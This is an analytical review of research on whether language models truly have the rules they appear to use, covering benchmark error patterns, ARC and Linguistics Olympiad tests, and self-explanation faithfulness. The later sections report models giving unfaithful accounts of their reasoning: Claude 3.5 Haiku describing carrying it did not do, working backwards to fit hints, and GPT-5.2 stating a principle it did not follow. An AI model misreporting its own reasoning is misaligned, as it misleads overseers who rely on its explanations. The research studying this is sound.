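These scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected the questions partly for being difficult for models. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Passing this filter also doesn't prove that a question exposes a lasting weakness. If each model got a question wrong 3 per cent of the time, the question would still have a 46 per cent chance of being kept, because the five models made 20 attempts in total.

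Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8 per cent on the seed prompts, lower than the best models' scores on the whole test. These mistakes don't show that the raters could not count or name colours.

### Do the errors cluster?

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and spread evenly over the prompts, it would pass about 70 per cent of families, because it answered 97.8 per cent of prompts correctly and its chance of getting 16 right in a row would be 0.978^16. It passed 92.4 per cent. For single-attempt scores of 96 to 98 per cent, the same calculation gives 52 to 72 per cent, and all five leading models passed a larger share of families than that.

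A higher family score means the system does better on most families, but since the total number of errors is the same, the errors must be concentrated in fewer families, which is the pattern to expect from a missing rule. For example, the short-carry adder makes errors only on sums with long carries, while an adder that makes errors at random makes them on all kinds of sums.

Wrong answers can also cluster for reasons other than a missing method. Astra got 2.2 per cent of its answers wrong and failed 7.6 per cent of families, so it got roughly 30 per cent of answers wrong in the families it failed. It may have consistently failed one of the four prompts in a family, or failed each of them some of the time. A model with no method for that kind of question would usually get more answers wrong.

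Some of the clustering comes from images. According to Kelly and colleagues, 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts contained images, so a prompt with an image was about twice as likely to get a wrong answer as one without. This difference is too small to explain Astra's score. If its errors were split the same way, allowing for images would raise the predicted share of families by less than one percentage point. Its errors must also be concentrated in particular families or prompts.

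A tester could also describe the neon sign to the model in words, giving each letter and its colour. A model that then answers correctly has the rule for finding the third letter and was misreading the picture. If it still fails, misreading the picture was not the only problem. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, which is consistent with many of the models' errors coming from misreading the image.

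Errors clustered very little in Vasileva's test, where models had to follow up to 12 instructions at once, such as writing an essay in exactly three paragraphs without the letter *e*. A model that broke one instruction was hardly more likely to break another. The average correlation was 0.067, on a scale where 1 means that two failures always occur together. Even moderate error rates therefore added up. With seven instructions, the best model, GPT-5.5, followed all of them less than half the time.

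Averaging across models can hide this independence. Given eight instructions, the 15 models followed each one about 41 per cent of the time on average, and all eight 5.7 per cent of the time. If every model had followed each instruction independently 41 per cent of the time, all eight would have been followed only 0.08 per cent of the time. Differences between models can produce such a gap even when each model follows instructions independently. If half the models followed each instruction 80 per cent of the time and the other half 2 per cent, the average would still be 41 per cent, but all eight would be followed about 8 per cent of the time, almost entirely by the better models.

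Clustered errors show that some questions are harder for the system than others, and a missing rule is one possible reason. To test for a missing rule, the tester should name the suspected type of question before looking at the errors. If one question in ten is of that type, three unrelated errors would all fall on it only once in 1,000 tests. But a tester who looks through 100 unrelated types afterwards has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one that covers all three errors by luck. The tester can then use new questions of the suspected type to check whether the pattern is real.

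### When is a failure only a failure of performance?

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a single failure rarely shows that an ability is missing. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor has good reason to suspect cheating or memorized answers, because understanding arithmetic would not explain the results. But a single failure may have an explanation that fits just as well with the student understanding arithmetic.

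They support this with examples of human error. People often judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible. Psychologists conclude that people sometimes use a rule of thumb instead of reasoning about combined probabilities, not that they can't do such reasoning. A language model's predictable mistakes might likewise reveal something about how it works without showing that it lacks the ability.

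If this defence allows any excuse, no number of wrong answers could count against a claim of competence. Someone could say that the short-carry adder understands carrying but gets distracted at the fifth column, or that Benny understood decimals and was always careless when he added them.

Grzankowski and colleagues partly guard against this by asking for a better explanation of the failure than that the ability is absent. A stricter test would require the excuse to predict something the tester can check. If tokens cause the trouble with "strawberry", spacing out the letters should help. If a long Tower of Hanoi run fails because of slips, checking each step should help. If an excuse predicts no improvement under any conditions, the tester has no reason to prefer it to the explanation that the method is missing.

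A permanent limit does not always show that the general method is missing. Nobody can add two million-digit numbers in their head, but a person who knows column addition can do it with enough paper and time, so their limit is memory. The single-layer network that Quirke and Barez studied, however, failed on sums no longer than the ones it had trained on, and extra working space would not have helped. It needed different training or more layers, which amounts to giving it a method it did not have.

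## Can a system that states the rule correctly also use it?

A child who correctly explains carrying in addition will probably carry correctly too. This is less certain with a language model, which may be repeating an explanation from its training text. Researchers have tested this by asking models for a rule and then setting tasks that require it. In these tests, models that state a rule correctly are more likely to use it correctly, but they still make many mistakes.

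### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues, who introduced keystone sets, asked seven language models to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku. Nine came from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases, such as continuing with a failing project because of the money already spent on it. The researchers marked the definitions themselves and accepted 211 of the 224 (94.2 per cent).

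A model that defined a concept correctly then had to do three kinds of task. In classification, it had to say whether an example fitted the concept. In generation, it had to write an example that also met extra conditions, such as including a particular word. In editing, it had to change an example so that the example fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. One editing task was to complete a haiku with a section missing.

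GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked it to supply the last word of the third line. It answered "soft", although it seemed to recognize afterwards that the two words do not rhyme.

Overall, the models misclassified about 28 per cent of examples and failed 40 per cent of the generation tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generation, failing 23 per cent of the tasks, and Qwen2-VL did worst, failing 62 per cent.

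### Objections to the failure rates

The paper itself gives the classification failure rate as 0.55, not 0.28. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to make 1 mean chance and 0 mean a perfect score:

rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The doubling has a reasonable interpretation. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, it gets half of its guesses wrong, so the doubled rate is the share of questions on which it guessed. We would expect a rate of 0.55 from a model that knew 45 per cent of the answers. Critics have objected that doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. Readers may wrongly take 0.55 to mean that the models got more than half of the examples wrong, especially because the table prints the doubled figure beside two that are not doubled. One critic mistakenly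 halved all three, which makes the models look better at generation and editing than they were.

A more serious objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks are not too hard for people, but they support this only with the earlier examples of mistakes unlike those people make. Each example is convincing, but the researchers picked them to make this point, so they can't show how often people would fail.

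Some of the tasks would probably be hard for people too. One generation task in game theory required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Sometimes no number could appear twice. An economics student might understand the concept and still get such a table wrong on the first try. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task they attempted, but only 18 and 27 per cent, respectively, of those on psychological biases, so the extra conditions may explain much of the difference.

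The classification tasks on biases had a different weakness. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct label was the one chosen by at least two of three psychologists. The models' answers differed from these labels in 31 to 41 per cent of cases. Without knowing how often the psychologists disagreed, we can't tell how many of these answers were real mistakes.

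### Judging their own examples

A model that fails to use a concept may be consistently applying a wrong version of it, as Benny did with decimals, or it may have no consistent version. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked each model whether its own text was an example.

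The paper doubles these rates too. Before doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 per cent. On game theory, Claude did so 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both reasoning models, did so only about 2 per cent of the time.

A system can do well on this check by agreeing with itself even when it is wrong, as Benny would have. DeepSeek-R1 almost always accepted its own examples but failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks.

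The researchers also tried a check that needs no human marking. After a model answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it had to write five more questions on the same concept, answer them, and grade its answers in a separate conversation. It also had to write and grade slightly wrong answers, so that it could not pass by approving everything. Its grades differed from the expected ones 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. When a model rejects an answer it gave as correct, it has misunderstood something either in answering or in grading, but a mistake it makes in both goes unnoticed.

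This argument counts every slip as a misunderstanding, so the bound applies to mistakes in general rather than to misunderstandings in particular. The two checks also rank the models in nearly opposite orders, so they do not measure a single trait that could be called incoherence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most on their own examples but were among the best at grading their own answers, while o3-mini's rate was under 2 per cent on the first check and 33 per cent on the second.

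All these models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. Similar gaps appear in some later models. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) asked models to describe recently coined Chinese words and give the original form of each. DeepSeek-V3.2 could not give the original form for 24 per cent of the words it had described correctly, and Gemma3-27B could not for 54 per cent. This may be a gap in memory more than a failure to use a rule, because a model can describe a word's meaning without having learned where the word came from.

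*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested models on direct questions about what characters in a story think and on questions that require using this knowledge to predict or judge behaviour. On one set of stories, accuracy was 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the questions about behaviour. Helpful context or further training closed part of the gap. If context alone is enough for a model to answer correctly, the model probably already had the ability but failed to use it.

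### Five uses of one rule

A model may have read the definition of a haiku thousands of times. It is less likely to have read the rule of a new puzzle, so stating that rule is better evidence that the model worked it out. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this idea to ARC tasks, the puzzles with coloured grids. The usual test asks only for the output that goes with one new input. They added five tasks on the same rule, each in a fresh conversation. Suppose the rule is that objects inside a yellow rectangle turn green:

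- To define the rule, the model writes a program that makes this change to any grid.
- To classify, it looks at five new pairs of grids and says which of them follow the rule. All five judgements must be right.
- To generate, it makes up a new pair that follows the rule.
- To edit, it repairs a pair in which something is wrong, for example an object inside the rectangle that has stayed red.
- To invert, it sees only an output grid and gives an input that would have produced it.

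A computer marks all of these. For each ARC task, one program generates new pairs and another works out the correct output for any input.

Five models each attempted 400 public ARC tasks twice. The table gives the percentage they passed. The last column shows what the score for all five would be if passing one task made a model no more likely to pass another.

| Model | Usual test | Define | Classify | Generate | Edit | Invert | All five | All five if independent |
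|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 | 20.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 | 8.1 |

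Requiring systems to pass all five tasks lowered their scores by 25 to 52 percentage points compared with the usual test. It also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 did worst on the usual test, but when all five tasks were required, it beat MiniMax M2.5 by 18 points and roughly equalled Claude Opus 4.6.

Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks on the same rule. If success on one task were unrelated to success on the others, GPT-5.4 would be expected to pass all five 34 per cent of the time (0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851). It passed 46.6 per cent, and every other model also exceeded the product of its own scores. Beger and colleagues explain that some rules are easier than others, so a model that passes one task on a rule is more likely to pass the rest.

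If a model failed only because it had not found the rule, it would fail all five tasks on the same puzzles, and its score for passing all five would equal its lowest score on any single task. This upper limit is about 74 per cent for GPT-5.4. The model's actual score is about a third of the way from the baseline to the limit, and Gemini's is about halfway. So on many puzzles, the models could use the rule in one way but not in another.

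Chance accounts for some of these mixed results. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in its first run and 188 in its second, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. In each run, it therefore failed at least one task on about a fifth of the puzzles it had fully passed in the other, although the rules had not changed.

The models did worst at defining or classifying and best at inverting, apart from Gemini, which did about equally well at generating and inverting. The tasks were marked to different standards, so these scores don't show that models can use a rule more easily than they can state it, which would be the opposite of what happened with haikus. A program had to work on about 300 grids, while an inversion had to be right for only one. A rule that was wrong for one grid in fifty would usually fail as a program but pass when used to invert a single grid.

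What counts as the right rule also depends on who writes the test. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, whose position decides the colour of the whole row. Another research group had written a program that extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions, but the examples don't show this division. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on grids from this broader collection, only about 3 per cent passed. They therefore used grids that closely resemble the examples for the main test, so a program counted as correct may still work only on the kind of grid the model had seen.

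### New puzzles

Developers have trained some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on the public ARC puzzles. To test the models on rules they could not have seen, Beger and colleagues made 50 new puzzles by hand. The models solved 17 to 64 per cent of these on the usual test, wrote a correct program for 6 to 25 per cent, and passed all five tasks for only 1 to 8 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 64 per cent on the usual test, 25 per cent for programs and 8 per cent for all five tasks, so most of its failures began with the rule. Across the models, about 85 per cent of the failed programs ran but gave a wrong grid, so bad code was seldom the reason. With 100 attempts per model, the differences between 1 and 8 per cent are too small to rank the models reliably.

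The new puzzles may also be harder than the public ones, so the drop does not show how much the models relied on having seen the public ones in training. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least one colleague other than its author solved it, and they estimated its difficulty from this informal check. The colleagues did only the usual test, so it is unknown how often people would pass all five tasks, though it is surely less often than they solve the puzzle.

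Most of the models ran at low reasoning settings to save money, which probably lowered their scores. When the researchers turned off Claude's extended reasoning on the public tasks, its score for all five fell from 37.6 to 21.8 per cent. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Wrong answers after a correct program

To compare what a model states with what it does, Beger and colleagues took the cases where a model's program worked on all the puzzle's original examples and checked whether the program agreed with the model's other answer. It did so 99.1 per cent of the time when the other answer was right, but only 21.1 per cent of the time when that answer was wrong. They conclude that models "frequently contradict" rules they have stated correctly.

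The 21.1 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program and the model must disagree about a pair of grids whenever the program is right and the model's judgement is wrong. They can agree only if the program has a fault that the original examples did not reveal, or if the marking rejected an answer for another reason, such as copying an example. The figure would therefore almost certainly be low, however rarely the model makes mistakes.

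It is more useful to know how often a model goes wrong after writing a correct program. The counts in the paper give this:

| Task after a correct program | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one pair | 7% | 3% (GPT-5.4) | 17% (MiniMax M2.5) |
| Generate a pair | 16% | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 22% (MiniMax M2.5) |
| Invert a grid | 10% | 7% (Kimi K2.5) | 14% (MiniMax M2.5) |

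These rates are much lower than the 28 per cent for classification and 40 per cent for generation among models that had defined a concept correctly in words. The comparison is rough because the models here are newer and the tasks are different. A working program must also state the rule more precisely than a definition does, so a vague phrase that happens to sound right is less likely to pass.

Even so, a model that has written a correct program for a rule and then gets one in six generated pairs wrong applies the rule less reliably than the program does. Each task was in a separate conversation, so the model could not consult its program and had to infer the rule again each time. It may sometimes have inferred a different one.

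### The Linguistics Olympiad

School linguistics competitions have long marked both the rules students state and the answers they give. In the International Linguistics Olympiad, secondary school students receive a small amount of material from a language they have probably never seen, such as a dozen sentences with translations. They have to work out the language's rules, explain them, and use them to translate new sentences. The jury marks the answers and each main rule in the explanation separately.

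In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave language models the five individual problems from the 2026 contest before the problems were published. Jury members then marked five sets of solutions using the same scheme they had used for the 255 contestants, without knowing which model had written each set. At least two jurors marked each problem and settled their differences by discussion.

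Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100 and would have come fourth. The lowest gold-medal score was 70.0. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. A combination of four medium-sized open models scored 20.3, even though the researchers used the official solutions to pick the best of the four answers to each question. Two small models from a public competition scored 5.9 and 2.5.

This is strong evidence that the best models can infer new rules, state many of them and use them. None of the models could have seen the problems, and prior knowledge of the languages seems to have helped little. When the researchers removed the languages' names and background from the problems, Claude's score on an automatic measure fell by 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

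The total combines the marks for rules and answers, so it does not show how often a model stated a rule correctly and then misapplied it. The jurors did note, however, that the models sometimes explained the same feature differently in different parts of a problem. Their clearest example comes from Gemini's work on Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. In the earlier questions, Gemini explained that nouns for objects come from colour words by reduplication (repeating all or part of a word). When the fourth question asked directly how colour words are formed, Gemini correctly answered that some are formed by reduplication and others by comparison.

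Gemini's two explanations contradict each other, but it wrote the later one without access to the earlier one, because Sánchez and colleagues prompted the models separately for each question. The contradiction shows that Gemini did not reach the same analysis every time it was given the same data, but not that it would have left the contradiction in place if it had answered all the questions together, as the contestants did.

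The fourth question may also have helped by indicating that the colour words were what needed explaining. If so, Gemini could work out more than the earlier explanations showed, and a tester who had asked only one question would have either overestimated or underestimated its understanding.

Jurors also found models that seemed to have a rule but did not state it. For Iquito, a language of Peru, some models gave one verb in the past tense and one in the future instead of naming the endings that mark the tenses, so they earned no marks for the rule. Weaker models hedged, and one wrote that the verb "typically" comes after the subject, although it always does in the data. For Komnzo, a language of New Guinea, some contestants but no models identified *-a-*, a short element that appears in sentences about the more distant past.

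Several models translated well from Komnzo into English but poorly from English into Komnzo. A translator into English can often guess the meaning from a few recognizable parts, whereas writing a Komnzo verb correctly requires getting every part right. Translation into the unfamiliar language is therefore a better test of whether a solver has the whole rule.

### What a correct statement is worth

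By a rough estimate from the ARC experiment's counts, the models got 16 per cent of generated pairs wrong when they had written a correct program and about 46 per cent wrong when they had not. For inverted grids, the figures are 10 per cent and about 27 per cent. A correct program is therefore good evidence that the model will use the rule correctly, though part of the difference arises because some rules are easier both to state and to use.

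The same evidence would be weaker if the model could have memorized the rule. In the 2025 test, nearly all the models could define nearly all the concepts, so a correct definition did little to distinguish models that could use a concept from those that could not. Asking for the rule is most informative when the rule is new, the statement has to be exact, and many systems fail to give one.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried crediting a model with a concept only if it classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept correctly. Adding the classifications only modestly raised the chance that the model would get ten further ones right. Ten in a row is a strict standard, since a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would manage it only about 60 per cent of the time, but a few right answers still did not identify the reliable models.

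Beger and colleagues tested this further with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks, leaving out those with trivial rules. They gave it ten new sets of the five tasks on each puzzle, but kept its original program and tested that on more grids. It passed 70 per cent of the sets, and failed at least one on 15 of the 20 puzzles. With the same 70 per cent chance on every set, it would be expected to pass all ten on fewer than one puzzle in 30, but it did so on five of the 20. It therefore seems to have used some of the rules very reliably and others much less so, a difference that one set of tasks could not show. On 11 of the 15 puzzles where it failed, two more sets were enough to reveal a failure. None of the programs that had passed failed later, even on 10,000 more grids.

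Varying the kind of question helped only modestly. On the same 20 puzzles, asking GPT-5.4 to do each of the five tasks once exposed a failure 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.2 per cent for doing one kind of task five times. Without the generation task, the difference nearly disappeared, with figures of 15.0 and 14.4 per cent.

The choice of question mattered more. In the classification task, some of the wrong pairs came from damaged programs and others from people's mistakes. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted none of the roughly 64 outputs from damaged programs but 47 per cent of the human mistakes. The other models accepted 60 to 71 per cent of the human mistakes. People's mistakes often come from a rule close to the right one, so rejecting them requires knowing exactly where the two rules differ. A tester with time for only a few follow-up questions should offer the system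 a plausible wrong answer like these, much as Piaget offered children a contrary view. The tester must first check that the examples rule the answer out, because a few coloured grids can fit more than one rule, and a system that accepts the "mistake" may have found another rule that fits.

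## Does the rule a system states describe how it reached its answers?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system produced its answer. This is different from being correct. Benny, the boy who wrote 5/10 as 1.5, explained his rule faithfully, since his answers followed it, but the rule was wrong. A pupil who copies 95 from a neighbour and then tells the teacher about carrying the one gives a correct explanation that isn't faithful.

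A language model can end up in the pupil's position without any intention to deceive. Its training text contains sums with their answers, and also people's explanations of addition. The model learns to produce the right numbers by whatever calculation works, and it learns to continue the explanations as a person would. Nothing in training checks that the model's explanations match its calculations.

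*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a model's report about itself counts as introspection only if the internal process it describes helped cause the report. Otherwise the model may just be imitating how people talk about themselves, and its report can still be true by luck. For example, a model that reports carrying the one after every addition would be right whenever it did carry, but the report would be no evidence that it had.

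### Tracing 36 + 59

The clearest known mismatch between the rule a system states and how it reached its answer involves addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately, and found two paths working in parallel.

One path estimated the size of the answer. Parts of the network that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a part that stands for sums near 92. The other path found the last digit. A part that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a part that stands for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

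The model had memorized the table of one-digit sums, as most people do, but it got the tens digit from an estimate rather than by carrying a one.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in a conversation, and asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features active, so the model had not switched to carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic "in its head".

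An examiner who saw only the conversation would have accepted the explanation, and might have wrongly concluded that the model's method works for numbers of any length, as carrying does. The traced method needs an estimate within about 5 of the right answer, which is easy enough for 36 + 59. But for two 20-digit numbers, an estimate that close would already contain nearly the whole answer, so the two paths would not be enough and the model would need some further method.

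### How the tracing worked and what it can't show

A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so examining individual units explains little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model's internal activity using 30 million replacement units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognize. To label a feature, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it. For addition, they also recorded which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated the feature.

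For a given question, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the other features and the answer. They then dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand, producing a diagram of the route from question to answer.

The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. To test such hypotheses, the researchers changed the activity inside the original model and observed the effect on its answers. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in some unexpected places, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore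 helps to produce the last digit, and isn't merely active at the same time.

The method has large gaps. The imitation does not reproduce the model's activity exactly, and it takes as given the steps that move information from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, but write that even in those the diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some untraced part of the network might also contribute something like a carry.

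A single sum also can't show how often a model's explanations are unfaithful. Anthropic describes both faithful and unfaithful explanations. When Claude wrote out how it found the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed the intermediate step it described, finding the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the tracing found no sign of it. When the question came with a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

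### Checking a stated rule against behaviour

Most testers can't trace a model's internal activity, but they can check whether its stated rule matches its behaviour. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide enough range of new examples, including unusual ones.

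Matching a system's answers is a weaker requirement than describing its process, because different processes can give the same answers. The researchers point out that a model that seems to follow the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" could be following "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. They consider the second rule possible but unlikely. This is the same difficulty as quus.

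Researchers trained GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020, to label strings of five words as true or false according to simple rules. To check that it had learned the rules, they also gave it misleading inputs, such as a string containing "parisian" when the rule required "paris". On ten kinds of rule, GPT-3 correctly labelled more than 90 per cent of both ordinary and misleading inputs. The researchers then showed it labelled examples and asked it to state the rule. It failed on all 200 rules they tried. Further training on correct explanations helped little. GPT-3 still never succeeded on seven of the ten kinds of rule, and it succeeded more than 15 per cent of the time on only one.

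Without special training, GPT-4 correctly stated 72 per cent of rules from examples in the prompt, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-3 under the same conditions. These figures cover only the three kinds of rule that each model classified best. GPT-3's failure also shows that a system's failure to explain a method is weak evidence that it lacks the method.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports a more surprising success. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names. For a function that divides by 3 and rounds down, one example gave the input 19 and the output 6. The training examples never included a question about what a function did. Even so, the model could sometimes write a function's definition when asked later, with no examples in the prompt. It could also sometimes work out which input would give a particular output. It failed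 to learn some functions, and the researchers describe the ability as unreliable.

No text the model had seen explained what these names meant, so the definition must have come from something it had learned from the examples. The researchers also tried putting up to 200 examples in the prompt instead. This worked less well, so the trained model probably wasn't recalling a few examples and working out the answer when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models could describe behaviour that researchers had trained them to show.

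Even so, a correct definition does not show how the model calculates the outputs. The model might divide by 3 and round down. Or it might have learned the definition as a separate fact about the function, and calculate the outputs by combining an estimate with other clues, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59.

### Rules for coloured grids

A stated rule can also show that a system reached a right answer in an unintended way. Beger and colleagues gave the 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model for the output grid and the rule. In the main comparison, the models received the grids as tables of numbers, each standing for a colour, and could run programs. The researchers sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

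In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. A person and o3 both gave that rule. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their code numbers, and take the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gives the right grid, but only because the middle colour happens to come second in that order.

o3 produced the correct grid for about 76 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73 per cent that people managed. But about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The figure was also about 27 per cent for Gemini and about 19 per cent for Claude. A test that marked only the grids would have missed this difference.

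The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that went with people's correct grids, because the rules were unclear or missing. If all of these rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise to about 26 per cent, close to o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not use a rule about code numbers. Nobody has tested whether people working from tables of numbers would take the same shortcuts.

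The rule a model states can also change from run to run. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, its rule for a puzzle fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of the cases they could compare. The percentages for each category therefore describe how often a model states that kind of rule, rather than a stable result for each puzzle.

The researchers compared each rule a model stated with the grid it produced, whether the grid was right or wrong. The two agreed in over 90 per cent of the cases examined. For grids given as tables of numbers, the rate was 98 per cent for o3, 94 per cent for Gemini and 92 per cent for Claude.

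This is evidence of faithfulness, but not proof. In the puzzle about the middle colour, Claude's complicated rule and the intended rule give the same grid, so we can't tell from the grid which one produced it. A model might also have settled on a grid first and then found a rule to fit. Or, because the requested format put the rule before the grid, a model could have drawn the grid by following the rule it had just written. The rule would then describe how it drew the grid, but not necessarily how it would solve the puzzle if nobody asked for a rule.

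Unusual rules are better evidence that a model's stated rule describes how it reached its answers. Few people have written about sorting colours by their code numbers, so a model is unlikely to be repeating that rule from its training data, as it could with the method of carrying in arithmetic. The rule most likely came from the model's own work on the puzzle.

When the models received pictures instead of numbers, they stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid:

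| Model | Stated the intended rule | Drew the right grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

The models often got the size of the grid wrong or put objects in slightly the wrong place. A tester who scored only the grids would have underestimated how often the models had found the rule.

With other pictures, models have failed to state the rule at all. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), researchers gave models example pictures in which different cues pointed to different objects, such as one in the foreground and one in the background. The answers supplied with the pictures always followed the same cue. The models mostly described all the objects but almost never named the cue that the answers followed. Naming the rule also barely changed how they answered.

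### Predicting new answers

Predicting a system's answers to new cases is a better test of an explanation than fitting answers it has already given. A rule that fits a past answer is easy to find, and two rules that fit the same one may predict different answers to the next case. Prediction is also closer to what a tester wants from an explanation of a general method, which is to know what the system will do with instances nobody has tried.

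In the simplest version, the model has to predict its own answers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a researcher asks the model to edit a text so that its answer would change, then gives it the edited text and checks whether the answer does change. A model could pass by rewriting the text so drastically that any system would change its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore also examines whether the edits are minimal and involve evidence that people would consider relevant.

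In a more demanding version, someone else makes the prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way on 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions. For example, a model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. The second question describes a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. Other language models then predict how the first model will answer the second question, once without seeing its explanation and once with it.

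The guesses made without the explanation matter because predictors can often guess right anyway, for instance by assuming that the answer will stay the same. Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the remaining room for improvement the explanation fills:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanations and 80 per cent with them, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made their predictions less accurate overall.

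All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have achieved a gain of 78 per cent. The measured gain was 36 per cent, so chance variation explains only part of the remaining mistakes.

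Some explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. This happened in 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The stated principle fits the first answer, and only the second case shows that GPT-5.2 did not use that principle to choose.

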